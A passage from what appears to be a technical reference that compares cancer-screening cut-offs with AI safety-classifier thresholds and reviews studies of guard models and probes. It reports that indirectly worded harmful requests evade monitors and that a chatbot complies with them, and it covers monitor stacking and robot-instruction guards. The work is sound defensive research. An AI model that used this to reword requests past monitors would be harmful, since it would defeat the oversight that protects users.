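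The most detailed readings come from the Netherlands, where the cut-off is 47 µg/g. In *Factors associated with interval colorectal cancer after negative FIT*, Breekveldt, Toes‐Zoutendijk and colleagues (2022) followed 2.15 million people with a negative first test, of whom 2,256 developed interval cancers. The reading was above 10 µg/g for 35% of the people who developed these cancers, compared with 5.5% of all negative tests. Lowering the cut-off to 10 µg/g would therefore recover about six times as many cancers as flagging the same number of negative tests at random.

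In the same data, the lower the reading, the more people would need follow-up to find each interval cancer. Among people with readings between 40 and 47, there was one interval cancer for every 91 negative tests. There was one for every 214 between 10 and 20, and one for every 393 between 2.6 and 10. Below 2.6, where the test cannot measure haemoglobin, there was one for every 1,669. Random selection from all the negative tests would find one for every 955.

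Just over half of the Dutch interval cancers, 1,143, were in the unmeasurable group, as were 88.6% of all negative tests. If cancers without a signal have the same readings as ordinary negative tests, as in the contaminated binormal model, 88.6% of them should be unmeasurable too. Then at most 1,143/0.886, or about 1,290 (57%), of the interval cancers had no signal. The other 43% or more must have bled enough to raise their readings, though not always enough to reach 10 µg/g.

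In the second Dutch round, only 24% of interval cancers had readings above 10 µg/g. The people with these cancers had all tested negative once already, and the first round had removed many of the cancers that bled enough to detect. This would leave fewer missed cancers that a lower cut-off could catch, although the study does not establish that it caused the decline.

Since 2015, the screening programme in Stockholm and Gotland has used a lower cut-off for women, sending them for colonoscopy at 40 µg/g and men at 80. *Interval cancer after two rounds of a Swedish population-based screening program* (Ribbing Wilén and Blom, 2023) reports 239 interval cancers after negative tests over two rounds. The test detected 68% of cancers in women and 64% in men. The paper estimates that with a cut-off of 80 for both sexes, the test would have detected a significantly smaller share of cancers in women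 than in men. The lower cut-off thus recovered cancers in practice. If Scotland adopted the 40 µg/g cut-off for women, Clark and colleagues expect the interval share among them to fall from 45% to 36%, which would require about 4,050 additional colonoscopies a year, an increase of 67%.

Some of the extra colonoscopies that find no cancer would still find advanced adenomas, which are growths that can become cancer. In a Dutch trial that offered colonoscopy from 10 µg/g upward, van Rossum, van Rijn and colleagues (2009) found cancer in 28 of the 428 people examined and advanced adenomas in another 161. They therefore count both when judging a cut-off in *Cutoff value determines the performance*. Scotland's figure of 400 positive tests per extra cancer would fall if it were calculated per extra cancer or advanced adenoma.

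### The recoverable share depends on the current cut-off

A cut-off of 10 µg/g would recover very different shares of the interval cancers in these programmes.

| Programme | Current cut-off at the time (µg/g) | Interval cancers | Recovered by a cut-off of 10 | Cancers below 10, as a share of all interval and screen-detected cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flanders | 15 | 1,534 | 8–17% | 11–12% |
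| Netherlands, first round | 47 | 2,256 | 35% | 10% |
| Scotland | 80 | 548 | 51% | 20% |
| Lothian | 80 | 257 | 47% | 25% |

The countries also differ in their tests, populations and definitions. The Flemish figures, for example, include cancers that had not yet spread beyond the innermost layer of the bowel. Lothian is part of Scotland, so the last two rows are not fully independent. Using only the Scottish cancers and varying the starting cut-off gives a cleaner comparison, because the patients and their readings stay the same. Lowering the cut-off to 10 µg/g would recover 65% of the misses if it started at 200 µg/g, 51% if it started at 80, 38% at 40 and 19% at 20.

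The reason, as with the Polish-language guard, is that raising a cut-off creates misses that restoring the old one would recover. The cancers below 10 µg/g stay missed throughout, but they make up a smaller share of a larger number of misses. The Flemish result comes from a programme that had already recovered most of what a lower cut-off can recover. It is often summarised as evidence that lower cut-offs barely help, but it is not a sound argument against a lower cut-off in Scotland.

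The last column is more useful for comparing tests because it does not depend on the current cut-off. It still varies from 10% to 25%, so the disease alone does not determine the share of cancers with little or no signal.

### Cancers that grew after the test

Some interval cancers may not have been misses. A tumour could have started after the test, or a harmless-looking growth could have become a cancer over the next two years. In either case, the negative result was correct at the time, and counting it as a false negative makes the test look worse than it was.

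Researchers disagree about how many interval cancers were already present at the time of the test. Clark and colleagues think that a cancer very rarely develops from nothing within two years and that most interval cancers were already present as cancers or precancerous growths. Tran and colleagues consider it unclear how many were missed and how many grew fast. In their data, 60% of the interval cancers appeared in the second year. These could have grown after the test, or they could have been slow tumours that took time to cause symptoms.

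The best way to find out how many missed cancers a lower cut-off would recover is to examine everyone, whatever their test reading. Ola and colleagues used data from 7,398 Germans who gave a stool sample before a screening colonoscopy. All 54 cancers that the colonoscopies found were therefore present when the sample was taken. At the Dutch cut-off of 47 µg/g, the test would have missed 11 of them. Lowering the cut-off to 10 µg/g would have recovered nine of these, but the other two had readings below 10.

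That is 82%, compared with 35% of the Dutch interval cancers, although both studies used tests from the same manufacturer. Eleven misses are too few for a precise percentage, but if the true share were 35%, nine or more out of 11 would be very unlikely. Many of the Dutch cancers with low readings were therefore probably absent, precancerous or too small to bleed at the time of the test.

The German figure has its own bias, because it includes slow-growing cancers that would have caused no symptoms for years. In an ordinary programme, such a cancer might be missed in one round and detected in the next, and it would then count as a success for the second test. A count of interval cancers therefore leaves out some misses, as well as including some cancers that were never missed. Breekveldt and colleagues note that nobody knows how many of the cancers found in a second round had been missed in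 the first, since people with negative tests do not have colonoscopies.

The objection matters less for the choice of cut-off, because someone with a reading of 30 and a precancerous growth would also have benefited from a colonoscopy, during which the doctor could have removed the growth. It mainly affects the cancers with the lowest readings. Those that arose after the test are neither recoverable nor structural misses, which is another reason the 57% calculated from the Dutch data is an upper limit on structural misses.

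It also changes the remedy. A more sensitive test would help detect tumours that were present but did not bleed, while more frequent testing would help detect tumours that grew later. Tran and colleagues doubt that annual tests would achieve much in Flanders, because 89% of the patients diagnosed in the second year had readings of 10 µg/g or less at screening. This argument is weak because the readings came from the original test, and a tumour that did not bleed then may well have bled a year later. They acknowledge this possibility but consider such tumours uncommon because readings were low at every stage of the disease, although those readings also came from the original test.

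### Re-reading mammograms

For a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, the radiologist's degree of suspicion serves as the score, in place of a haemoglobin reading. The threshold is the level of suspicion at which the radiologist recalls the woman for further tests. To find out why a cancer was missed, screening programmes have radiologists re-examine the earlier image.

*Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* describes the usual three categories of interval cancer. A "false negative" is a cancer that the first readers missed or misinterpreted. "Minimal signs" are traces that reviewers can see in retrospect but consider too subtle to count as a miss. In a "true negative", the mammogram shows nothing, though a cancer appeared later. A true negative is like an unmeasurable reading on the stool test, and minimal signs are like a reading below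 the cut-off. Recalling every woman with minimal signs would catch the cancers in that category, but healthy women have similar non-specific signs.

*Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer* divides false negatives into lesions that the radiologist did not notice and lesions that the radiologist noticed but did not find suspicious enough for recall. As in the search model, a lower recall threshold helps only with the lesions that the radiologist noticed. For the others, a second reader or a computer program that marks suspicious areas would be a better remedy.

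According to the same article, up to 50% of breast cancers show visible findings on earlier mammograms, from minor, benign-looking changes to obvious tumours. *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening*, a report on a trial of three-dimensional mammography, divides cases similarly. Five radiologists reviewed 110 negative examinations of women who later had an interval cancer or a cancer detected at the next screening. They first read the images without knowing the outcome. In 53 cases, all five gave both breasts the lowest score, and the researchers classified these as true negatives. In the other 57, at least one radiologist had some suspicion, and the group then discussed the images with the later findings available.

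The 57 cases are an upper estimate of what a lower threshold could recover. Five readers are more likely than one to produce at least one mark on a normal image, and a mark in the wrong place does not mean that the cancer was visible. To estimate this fairly, we would need to know what share of healthy women's images the same five readers would have marked, which is the equivalent of chance recovery.

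Knowing the outcome makes a cancer easier to see. *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* describes a pilot study in which reviewers who knew they were looking at interval cancers classified more of them as positive than reviewers who saw the same images during routine work. In a British study reported in *British Society of Breast Radiology Annual Scientific Meeting 2018*, Godden, Russell and colleagues (2018) compared radiologists' first decisions with the same radiologists' later reviews. At review, the radiologists reversed 53 of their 85 decisions not to recall a woman. The comparison covered only cancers the reviewers had judged visible, at least with hindsight, so the reversal rate for all interval cancers would be lower. Some of the reversals may also reflect ordinary inconsistency between two readings.

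Researchers reduce hindsight bias by hiding the outcome from reviewers. They may mix the images with those of healthy women, or have reviewers judge the earlier mammogram before they see the one that revealed the cancer. The stool test avoids this bias because the laboratory records the reading before anyone knows who has cancer. AI developers who investigate a missed output can check the stored classifier score and have someone review the text. Hindsight doesn't affect the stored score, but a reviewer who rereads the text after an incident may consider the harm obvious. To judge whether a classifier could have recognised the harm, the reviewer should read the text among harmless ones, without knowing its history.

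### What carries over to AI classifiers

In AI classifiers too, the number of misses that a lower threshold can recover depends on the current threshold, because this dependence requires only a score and a cut-off. A developer who reports that a lower threshold recovered few misses has tested only one starting point. A classifier with the same scores but a higher threshold would have more recoverable misses, as Scotland's screening programme does. At every cut-off that Ola and colleagues examined, at least 2.6% of participants tested positive, which is a higher rate than many operators who block outputs would accept. The medical figures cannot predict whether AI classifiers have a comparable share of misses just below their thresholds, because that depends on the classifiers' own scores.

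Screening programmes also show that a score below the cut-off can justify a response short of a full investigation. *Risk-adapted intervals for colorectal cancer screening using fecal immunochemical tests* explores using these readings to decide how soon a person should repeat the test. In the Netherlands, the 11% of people with a negative but measurable reading had about half of the interval cancers. Anthropic's two-stage system similarly responds to a first flag with a closer check instead of a block. To catch cases that give no signal on the first test, a second test needs to detect something the first does not. Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this in *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*: when a positive result on either of two tests counts as positive, the combination performs better if the tests' scores are less correlated among diseased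 patients.

A tumour does not bleed less because a health service has published its cut-off, so Scotland can use last year's readings to plan next year's colonoscopies. People who want harmful outputs, however, can reword a refused request and keep the wording that works. The harmful outputs then score lower than those the operator used to set the threshold, so a measured recovery rate can become outdated even if the classifier does not change. The medical comparison is closer for harmful outputs that arise by accident, because only users who try to avoid detection cause this problem.

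The other major difference is that cancer usually causes symptoms, after which pathologists examine the tumour and a registry records the diagnosis. The Belgian registry that Tran and colleagues used is more than 98% complete for Flanders. A harmful reply that passes an output classifier may never be noticed, and even if it is, whether it counts as harmful depends on a written policy and a reviewer's judgement.

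An operator therefore has to look for misses among the unflagged outputs, and the choice of which outputs to review affects which misses are found. Van Rossum and colleagues could not calculate the sensitivity of their test because nobody with a reading below 10 µg/g had a colonoscopy. An operator who reviews only outputs that scored just below the threshold likewise leaves the lowest-scoring outputs unchecked. A slightly lower threshold would catch every miss in that sample, so the classifier will appear to have no structural misses.

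## Guards tested on harmful requests that are worded indirectly

A study can avoid that mistake by starting with items already known to be harmful and recording every item's score, flagged or not. Sripad Karne does this with chatbot requests in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, a preprint from September 2026. Every monitor in the study reads either the request or the chatbot's activations as it processes the request. None reads the reply, so the recovery rates are weak evidence about output classifiers.

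### One request in three wordings

Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks and had a language model rewrite each one as an indirect version that implies the aim, a direct version that states it plainly, and a blunt version that states it with nothing softened. Two language models checked that all three versions asked for the same thing, and two people checked a sample of 100. The people found the request unchanged in 97% and 100% of cases, and picked the indirect version as the least explicit in 88% and 83%. They often ranked the direct version as more explicit than the blunt one, so the contrast between indirect wording and the other two is the most reliable part of the data. The rewriting model refused 29 further requests, mostly about biology, so the results may not hold for that kind of harm.

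Google's chatbot Gemma-4-31B-IT answered far more requests when they were worded indirectly. Karne sampled eight replies to each version and counted a request as answered if at least one reply complied. The chatbot answered 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. It refused the blunt version of 344 requests but answered a softer version, nearly always the indirect one. A guard's misses matter most in this group, because the chatbot does not refuse the softer wording itself.

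Karne tested whether softly worded requests are simply milder requests, which a monitor would be right to pass. Two automated graders compared the replies with the original request instead of the softened one. For 297 of the 344 requests (86%), both graders rated at least one reply harmful. Two people rated a sample of 200 replies and considered nearly all of them harmful.

The seven monitors are four guards, two probes and Latent Guard. Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard label the request directly, while gpt-oss-safeguard first reasons about a written policy. The two probes read Gemma's activations, one at the last token of the request and the other over the whole input. Latent Guard compares the activations for a request with the averages for 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. Each monitor's threshold flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless WildChat prompts and stayed the same for all three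 wordings.

All seven monitors flagged fewer requests when the wording was indirect. Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the blunt requests and 15% of the indirect ones, Qwen3Guard 99% and 40%, WildGuard 99% and 54%, and gpt-oss-safeguard 76% and 59%.

The guards also did worse on requests that the chatbot answered than on those it refused. Among the indirect requests, Llama Guard 3 caught 26% of the refused ones and only 4% of the answered ones. The gap was smaller for the other guards, and smallest for gpt-oss-safeguard, which caught 63% and 55%. With the four guards pooled, the gap appeared in each of eight categories of harm, which suggests that it was not simply due to the chatbot refusing the most serious requests. A benchmark that counts every harmful request equally therefore overstates what a guard adds to the chatbot's own refusals.

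### What a lower threshold recovers

The preprint's threshold sweep shows how many of the 344 requests each monitor missed at different false-positive rates. The last column is this reference's own calculation from the published counts.

| Monitor | Missed at 1% | Missed at 2% | Missed at 5% | Missed at 10% | Misses recovered, 1% to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 177 | 133 | 80 | 39 | 78% |
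| Qwen3Guard | 245 | 164 | 103 | 85 | 65% |
| Attention probe | 259 | 208 | 130 | 93 | 64% |
| Linear probe | 270 | 209 | 160 | 107 | 60% |
| Latent Guard | 261 | 241 | 199 | 170 | 35% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 321 | 309 | 294 | 272 | 15% |

The table leaves out gpt-oss-safeguard because its scores are so close together near the maximum that no threshold gave a rate of 5% or 10%. Raising the rate from 1% to 10% would recover 9% of misses by chance, as calculated earlier. Most monitors recovered far more, but Llama Guard 3 recovered 49 of its 321 misses, compared with 29 expected by chance.

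In the last step, from 5% to 10%, chance alone would recover 5% of the remaining misses. WildGuard recovered 51%, a larger share than in either earlier step, so a still lower threshold would probably have caught more. Qwen3Guard recovered only 17%, down from 33% and 37% in the first two steps, which suggests that many of its remaining 85 misses carry little signal. Llama Guard 3 recovered 7%, barely more than chance.

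Karne's conclusion that loosening the threshold "does not close the gap" is consistent with these figures, because the gap is the ratio of recall on refused requests to recall on answered ones. That ratio stays above 1 for every monitor at every threshold in the sweep, but it indicates little about how many misses are recoverable. WildGuard at a 10% rate still has a ratio of 1.1, yet it misses only 39 of the 344 requests. Karne also reports that the guards still pass more than a third of the 344 at 10%. This is an average over four guards, and Llama Guard 3 raises it considerably; the other three pass about 22%.

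In a service where one request in 1,000 is harmful and indirectly worded, lowering the threshold so that the false-flag rate rises from 1% to 10% adds about 220 false flags per additional catch with WildGuard and about 630 with Llama Guard 3. An operator who runs a second check on flagged requests may accept 220, but one who blocks them probably can't. At a false-flag rate of 0.1%, WildGuard missed 298 of the 344 indirectly worded requests and Qwen3Guard missed all of them.

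### The benign pool behind the threshold

All of these false-positive rates are for WildChat prompts. Karne repeated the calibration on a second pool of benign prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of real conversations. At the thresholds that flagged 1% of the WildChat pool, the monitors flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of the new one. Flagging only 1% of the new pool required higher thresholds, at which the monitors flagged just 0.2% to 0.5% of the WildChat pool.

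With the new thresholds, WildGuard's misses rose from 177 to 258 and Qwen3Guard's from 245 to 330. Qwen3Guard caught 99 of the 344 requests at the old threshold and 14 of the same requests at the new one, although both thresholds were set for a 1% false-positive rate. The WildChat pool is 46% English and the LMSYS pool 79%, and 28% of the LMSYS prompts contain markers where personal data was removed. Either the language mix or the markers might raise the scores of harmless prompts.

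Calibration on unusually tame prompts causes the opposite error, too many false positives. When Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated on curated instructions, 19 of 20 combinations of detector and language model exceeded the 5% false-positive tolerance on WildChat. The small size of the curated set, 200 prompts, does not explain this, because one detector had a lower false-positive rate when calibrated on equally small samples of real users' prompts. Thresholds also transferred better between two collections of real prompts than from the curated set to either of them.

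A threshold that is too low makes a detector look better than it is. In the same study, a linear probe with a threshold set on curated prompts caught 95% of attacks but also flagged about 20% of real users' harmless prompts. With the threshold recalibrated on real prompts, it caught 71%. Published recall is therefore a poor guide to performance unless the harmless prompts used to set the threshold resemble the traffic that the classifier will screen.

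Recalibrating a detector's threshold can correct its false-positive rate, but it can't make the detector's scores better at separating attacks from harmless text. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tests detectors of prompt injection, an attempt to hijack a model with planted instructions. The paper sets thresholds on several sources of harmless text in turn, including documents of the same kind as those that carried the attacks. On attacks hidden in documents, AUROCs were between 0.42 and 0.62, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. One detector scored the harmless documents so high that limiting false positives to 1% required setting the threshold at the maximum score, where it missed 98% of one kind of attack and 99% of another. The paper calls these attacks "indirect" because they arrive through a document, not because they are worded indirectly.

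### Why indirect wording lowers the score

The guards flag the same request less often when it is worded indirectly, which suggests that they respond to bluntness. But the rewritten texts also differ in other ways, such as length and vocabulary. Karne therefore ran a steering test on Qwen3Guard, adding a fixed vector (a list of numbers) to the guard's activations without changing the text.

Karne calculated the vector from half of the requests, as the average difference between the guard's activations for the blunt and the indirect versions. Karne then added it, at various strengths, to the guard's activations for the indirect requests in the other half, using only those the chatbot had answered. Without steering, the guard flagged 26% of these requests. Adding one fifth of the average difference raised this to 57%, and adding the full difference raised it to 100%.

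Three control experiments help to interpret this result.

| Vector added to the activations | Flagged at half strength | Flagged at full strength |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt minus indirect | 91% | 100% |
| The same, with the harm component removed | 57% | 85% |
| Blunt minus indirect, from harmless prompts only | 70% | 96% |
| Random vector of the same length | 28% | 26% |

The random vector changed almost nothing, so disturbing the activations does not by itself explain the effect. In another control, Karne removed the part of the vector that points along the guard's harm direction, which is the average difference between its activations for harmful and harmless prompts. At half strength, about half the effect remained, although the guard's activations hardly moved along that direction. The most informative control used a vector calculated from 450 harmless prompts, rewritten at the same three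 levels of explicitness. Because these prompts are harmless, the vector can only reflect how they are worded, but it still led the guard to flag 96% of the harmful requests.

The guard's verdict thus depends strongly on how bluntly a request is worded, separately from what it asks for. Karne says the test is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it, since it covers only one guard and removing one direction does not remove all information about harm. Another useful control would be to steer harmless requests in the same way. If the guard then flagged those too, the explanation would stand, but steering would be useless as a fix.

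The chatbot's own activations show a similar dependence. Karne measured where requests lie along the chatbot's harm direction, in standard deviations above the average harmless prompt. Indirect requests that the chatbot refused averaged 3.1, and those it answered averaged 1.2. Latent Guard uses this direction, and at a 1% false-positive rate its threshold is 2.1, between the two averages. At a 10% rate the threshold drops to 1.1, but half of the answered requests still fall below it. A monitor built on these activations tends to miss the requests that the chatbot fails to refuse, because those requests have low readings along the harm direction.

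This weakness probably comes from the training data. If a style of wording appears mostly under one label, a classifier can use the style as a shortcut for the label. *GLiGuard* (2026), which introduces another guard, lists harm implied through indirect phrasing among that guard's misses. Guards that read replies can learn a different shortcut. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) found that in two training sets, replies to harmful prompts are almost always labeled harmless if they contain refusal phrases, and that guards treat such phrases as a sign of safety. An output classifier may therefore have similar blind spots even if the bluntness of the user's request does not affect it.

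### Retraining at the same false-positive rate

If the training data caused the misses, training on different data should reduce them. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and kept the other 197 for testing, so that no version of a test request appeared in training. Karne set a new threshold for each retrained guard so that it flagged 1% of the WildChat pool.

The next table gives averages over three training runs. Recall covers the 105 test requests that the chatbot answers when they are worded indirectly. XSTest is a set of 250 harmless prompts that contain a word associated with harm, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

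| Fine-tuning data | Recall | Harmless indirect prompts flagged | XSTest prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests in original wording, ordinary harmless prompts | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings, ordinary harmless prompts | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests, both in three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
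| The same, plus harmless requests with harm words and a penalty for changing harmless scores | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% |

Training on both harmful and harmless requests in three wordings raised the guard's recall from 24% to 89% at the same 1% rate. Lowering the original guard's threshold achieves much less. In the sweep, its recall was 45% at a 2% rate, 62% at 5% and 68% at 10%. These figures are inconsistent with the preprint's remark that the original guard matches the retrained ones at 5 to 10%. At the stricter 0.1% rate, the original guard caught none of the 105 requests, while the guards in the last two rows caught 47% and 60%.

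This shows that the problem is in the scoring function. The retrained guard receives the same requests as the original, so the text must have contained enough information to recognise most of them. The written policy is not the obstacle either, because the original guard flagged 99% of the same requests when they were worded bluntly. Llama Guard 3 is a clearer example. Its misses were structural for the old score, since a lower threshold recovered them at little more than the chance rate. The same training on both kinds of requests still raised its recall on the 105 test requests from 5% to 90% at a 1% false-positive rate.

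Karne did not retrain the two probes or Latent Guard, so the experiment does not show what causes their misses. The cause may be the way they use the chatbot's activations, or the activations may no longer contain the information they need.

The gain from 24% to 89% probably overstates what an operator could expect on other requests. The test requests come from the same benchmarks as the training requests, and the same language model rewrote both. Harmless WildChat prompts also tend to be about different topics from harmful requests, so the guard may have learned to recognise sensitive topics as well as harmful aims. On 24 other sets of harmful requests, average recall rose from 44% to 55%. On those that use persuasion techniques, it rose from 8% to 36%, so the guard still missed most of them.

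### What retraining costs on harmless text

The guard trained with indirect wording only in harmful requests learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm. It flagged 16.1% of harmless prompts rewritten in indirect wording, although it met the 1% limit on ordinary harmless prompts. Adding harmless prompts in the same three wordings to its training data reduced the 16.1% to 1.1%.

Fine-tuning also made the guard more likely to flag prompts that contain harm words. The share of XSTest prompts it flagged rose from 0.4% to 9.4%. That share was even higher when the training data left out the indirect versions, so the rewriting did not cause the increase. A common remedy is to add "hard negatives", harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Karne added 1,350 of these from a benchmark called OR-Bench, but the rate on XSTest fell by only about one percentage point and the gain on the 24 external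 sets disappeared. When Karne added them to the training data for the guard trained on harmful requests in their original wording, recall dropped to 4%. OR-Bench prompts are mostly indirect requests on sensitive subjects labeled "safe", so this guard learned to treat indirect wording as harmless.

A better method put harm words into harmless prompts too, at all three levels of explicitness, and penalized moving harmless scores away from the original guard's. This halved the share of XSTest prompts flagged to 4.8%, though recall on persuasive requests fell by 13 percentage points. The increase in flagged XSTest prompts varies between guards. With Llama Guard 3, the share rose from 1.6% to 29.6% without the extra prompts and the penalty, and to 13.3% with them.

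Despite these drawbacks, the sweep shows that retraining can raise recall while lowering false positives on both WildChat and XSTest, so the gain does not come merely from false positives that the WildChat pool fails to show. When set to flag 10% of the WildChat pool, the original guard flags 11.2% of XSTest prompts and catches 68% of the harmful requests. The guard from the last row of the table, set to flag 1% of the pool, flags 4.8% of XSTest prompts and catches 88% of the harmful requests. At 0.1%, it flags no XSTest prompts and still catches 60%.

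Other developers have tried similar remedies. The training data for *HaloGuard 1.0* pairs each harmful subcategory with harmless text on the same topic, using the same sensitive vocabulary where possible, so that only the intent differs. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) trains guards to state the user's intent as well as label the prompt. With ordinary fine-tuning, its models often described a harmless intent correctly but still labelled the prompt harmful, apparently because of keywords in the prompt.

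### Stacked monitors

An operator might hope that a second monitor would catch what the first one misses. If a stack flags a request whenever either monitor does, a harmful request gets through only when both miss it. For miss rates m₁ and m₂, the share that gets through is

m₁m₂ + φ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

where φ is the correlation between the two monitors' misses. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, use the same coefficient to express the combined sensitivity of two medical tests.

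In Karne's data, the monitors' misses are usually positively correlated. With each monitor at its own 1% threshold, WildGuard missed 177 of the 344 requests and gpt-oss-safeguard missed 153. If their misses had been independent, the two would have had about 79 in common, but they had 108 (φ ≈ 0.34). *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two tests are positively dependent, the second is less sensitive among the cases that the first called negative. WildGuard caught 49% of all 344 requests, but only 29% of those that gpt-oss-safeguard had missed.

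Stacking guards also combines their false positives. This pair, the best of 21, flagged 1.8% of the benign pool. With its threshold set to flag the same 1.8%, gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116 requests, so adding the second guard caught only eight more. When Karne limited each pair's combined false-positive rate to 1%, flagging a request if either monitor flagged it never beat the best single guard. The best pair missed 163 requests, gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 153, and a stack of all seven monitors missed 184.

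Overlapping misses only partly explain this result. To keep their combined false-positive rate within 1%, both guards need stricter thresholds. At those thresholds, the best pair would have missed 149 harmful outputs even if the two guards' misses were unrelated, so the stricter thresholds alone removed nearly all the benefit of using two guards. Averaging the two guards' scores, after converting them to ranks in the benign pool, worked better and reduced the misses to 133, but this was the only pair for which averaging beat the best single guard.

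Operators therefore need to measure a stack of safeguards as a whole. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports that, in every comparison precise enough to show a difference, the stack let through more attacks than separate measurements of its parts predicted.

### Instructions to robots

*What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (Karne and Balaji, October 2026) applies the same design to a case where the threshold was clearly part of the problem. It tests vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. These models cannot refuse, so a separate monitor does the screening. The guards here also read requests rather than outputs.

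The instructions asked for one of five ordinary kitchen tasks and gave a harmful reason, such as making a dog ill. Within each set, the task stayed the same while the harmful reason was implied, stated plainly or announced bluntly. Each set also included a control with a harmless reason of similar length. In a simulated kitchen, the main robot model completed 95 to 97% of the tasks regardless of the reason. A second model failed whenever the instruction included any reason, even a harmless one, so its failures were not evidence of caution.

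With the thresholds set on the 10,000 WildChat prompts, Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard flagged at least 92% of the blunt instructions but at most 6% of those that implied harm. Karne and Balaji then reset the thresholds on 71 harmless robot instructions from another dataset. The table shows the share of runs in which the robot completed a harmful task without being flagged.

| Guard | Harm | Chat threshold | 1 of 71 flagged | 2 of 71 flagged | 7 of 71 flagged |
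|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Plainly stated | 66% | 19% | 14% | 11% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Implied | 87% | 75% | 70% | 62% |
| WildGuard | Plainly stated | 97% | 46% | 31% | 6% |
| WildGuard | Implied | 95% | 58% | 50% | 13% |
| Qwen3Guard | Plainly stated | 94% | 85% | 19% | 0% |
| Qwen3Guard | Implied | 95% | 90% | 61% | 33% |

For plainly stated harm, much of the problem was the threshold, which was designed for chat. The guards gave these instructions higher scores than the harmless controls, with AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99, but nearly all the scores were below the threshold. Lowering it to allow two false positives among the 71 harmless instructions reduced unflagged runs to between 14% and 31%. Implied harm was harder to separate from the controls, with AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.95, and at least half of those runs still went unflagged at the lower threshold.

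Lowering each guard's threshold until it flagged seven harmless instructions instead of one recovered 78% of the implied-harm misses for WildGuard, 63% for Qwen3Guard and 17% for Llama Guard 3. Chance alone would recover about 9%. The percentages are almost the same as in the chat study, which may be partly luck, but the guards also rank in the same order. Qwen3Guard's result is less reliable because, at its lowest threshold, it flagged 13 of the 51 harmless controls (25%), compared with 10% of the other harmless instructions.

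A pool of 71 items is very small for setting a threshold. At the strictest setting, the threshold depends entirely on the one or two harmless instructions with the highest scores. When a second harmless instruction was allowed to exceed it, the share of runs with plainly stated harm that Qwen3Guard failed to flag fell from 85% to 19%. The 95% confidence interval for the 85% is 5% to 98%, so that figure is almost useless for predicting how the guard would perform with a larger pool.

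Human annotators, who did not know which version they were reading, saw harmful intent in 82% of the instructions with implied harm and in 10% of the harmless controls. The instructions therefore usually contain enough information to recognise the harm, so a guard is not generally right to pass them as ambiguous. This does not show that anyone could recognise the harm with only 1% false alarms. WildGuard did about as well as the annotators at a similar false-positive rate. At its lowest threshold, it flagged 5 of the 51 controls, about 10%, and left 13% of the implied-harm runs unflagged.

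Karne and Balaji also tested linear probes on the activations, which separated harmful from harmless instructions almost perfectly in the language and vision-language models from which developers had built the robot models. After robot training, the probes' AUROC for implied harm was lower by 0.27 in one model family and 0.20 in the other, compared with 0.14 and 0.03 for blunt harm. Some of the original separation may reflect vocabulary, since a classifier that only counted words reached 0.97 on implied harm. The decline still suggests that the activations lost information about harm, which would not affect a text guard, although the information may remain in a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

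## Guard scores that shift with language, text length or a model update

In the chat study, indirect wording lowered the scores of harmful requests, while the harmless prompts used to set the threshold stayed the same. A different language, a longer text or an update to the underlying model can shift the scores of harmful and harmless texts together. If both shift by the same amount, they remain as far apart as before, and the new misses occur only because the threshold is now in the wrong place.

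Suppose harmless scores in English have a mean of 0, harmful scores have a mean of 3, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of harmless items and 75% of harmful ones. In a second language, every score is lower by 1, so the same threshold flags only 0.04% of harmless items and 37% of harmful ones. Lowering it to 1.33 restores both original rates and recovers 60% of the misses. The AUROC within each language is 0.98, so it can't be used to detect this shift. If only the harmful scores had fallen, returning to 75% recall would mean flagging 9% of harmless items. The share of harmless items flagged after lowering the threshold therefore depends on whether their scores fell too, and by how much.

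The evidence on all three kinds of shift comes from classifiers that read requests, so detection rates for replies may differ.

### Harmful requests in low-resource languages

Chatbots refuse harmful requests less reliably in languages with little training text. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) measured this in 23 languages with three chatbots released in 2024. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. Ten languages with more than 1% count as high-resource, and six with less than 0.1% (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba) as low-resource. The test set for each language has 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, mostly machine-translated from English.

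| Chatbot | Harmful prompts refused, high-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% |

Earlier researchers thought this gap arose because a chatbot represents low-resource languages less well, so its activations for harmful and harmless prompts overlap. If so, no threshold on those activations could recover the misses. Aziz and colleagues tested whether the activations do separate the two kinds of prompt but the chatbot fails to act on the difference.

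They used a harmfulness direction, built in the same way as the harm direction in Karne's study. For each prompt, they took the chatbot's activations h at the last token in one layer. They averaged these over harmful prompts in the ten high-resource languages (μ_H) and over harmless prompts in the same languages (μ_N), and scaled the difference to length 1:

v = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖

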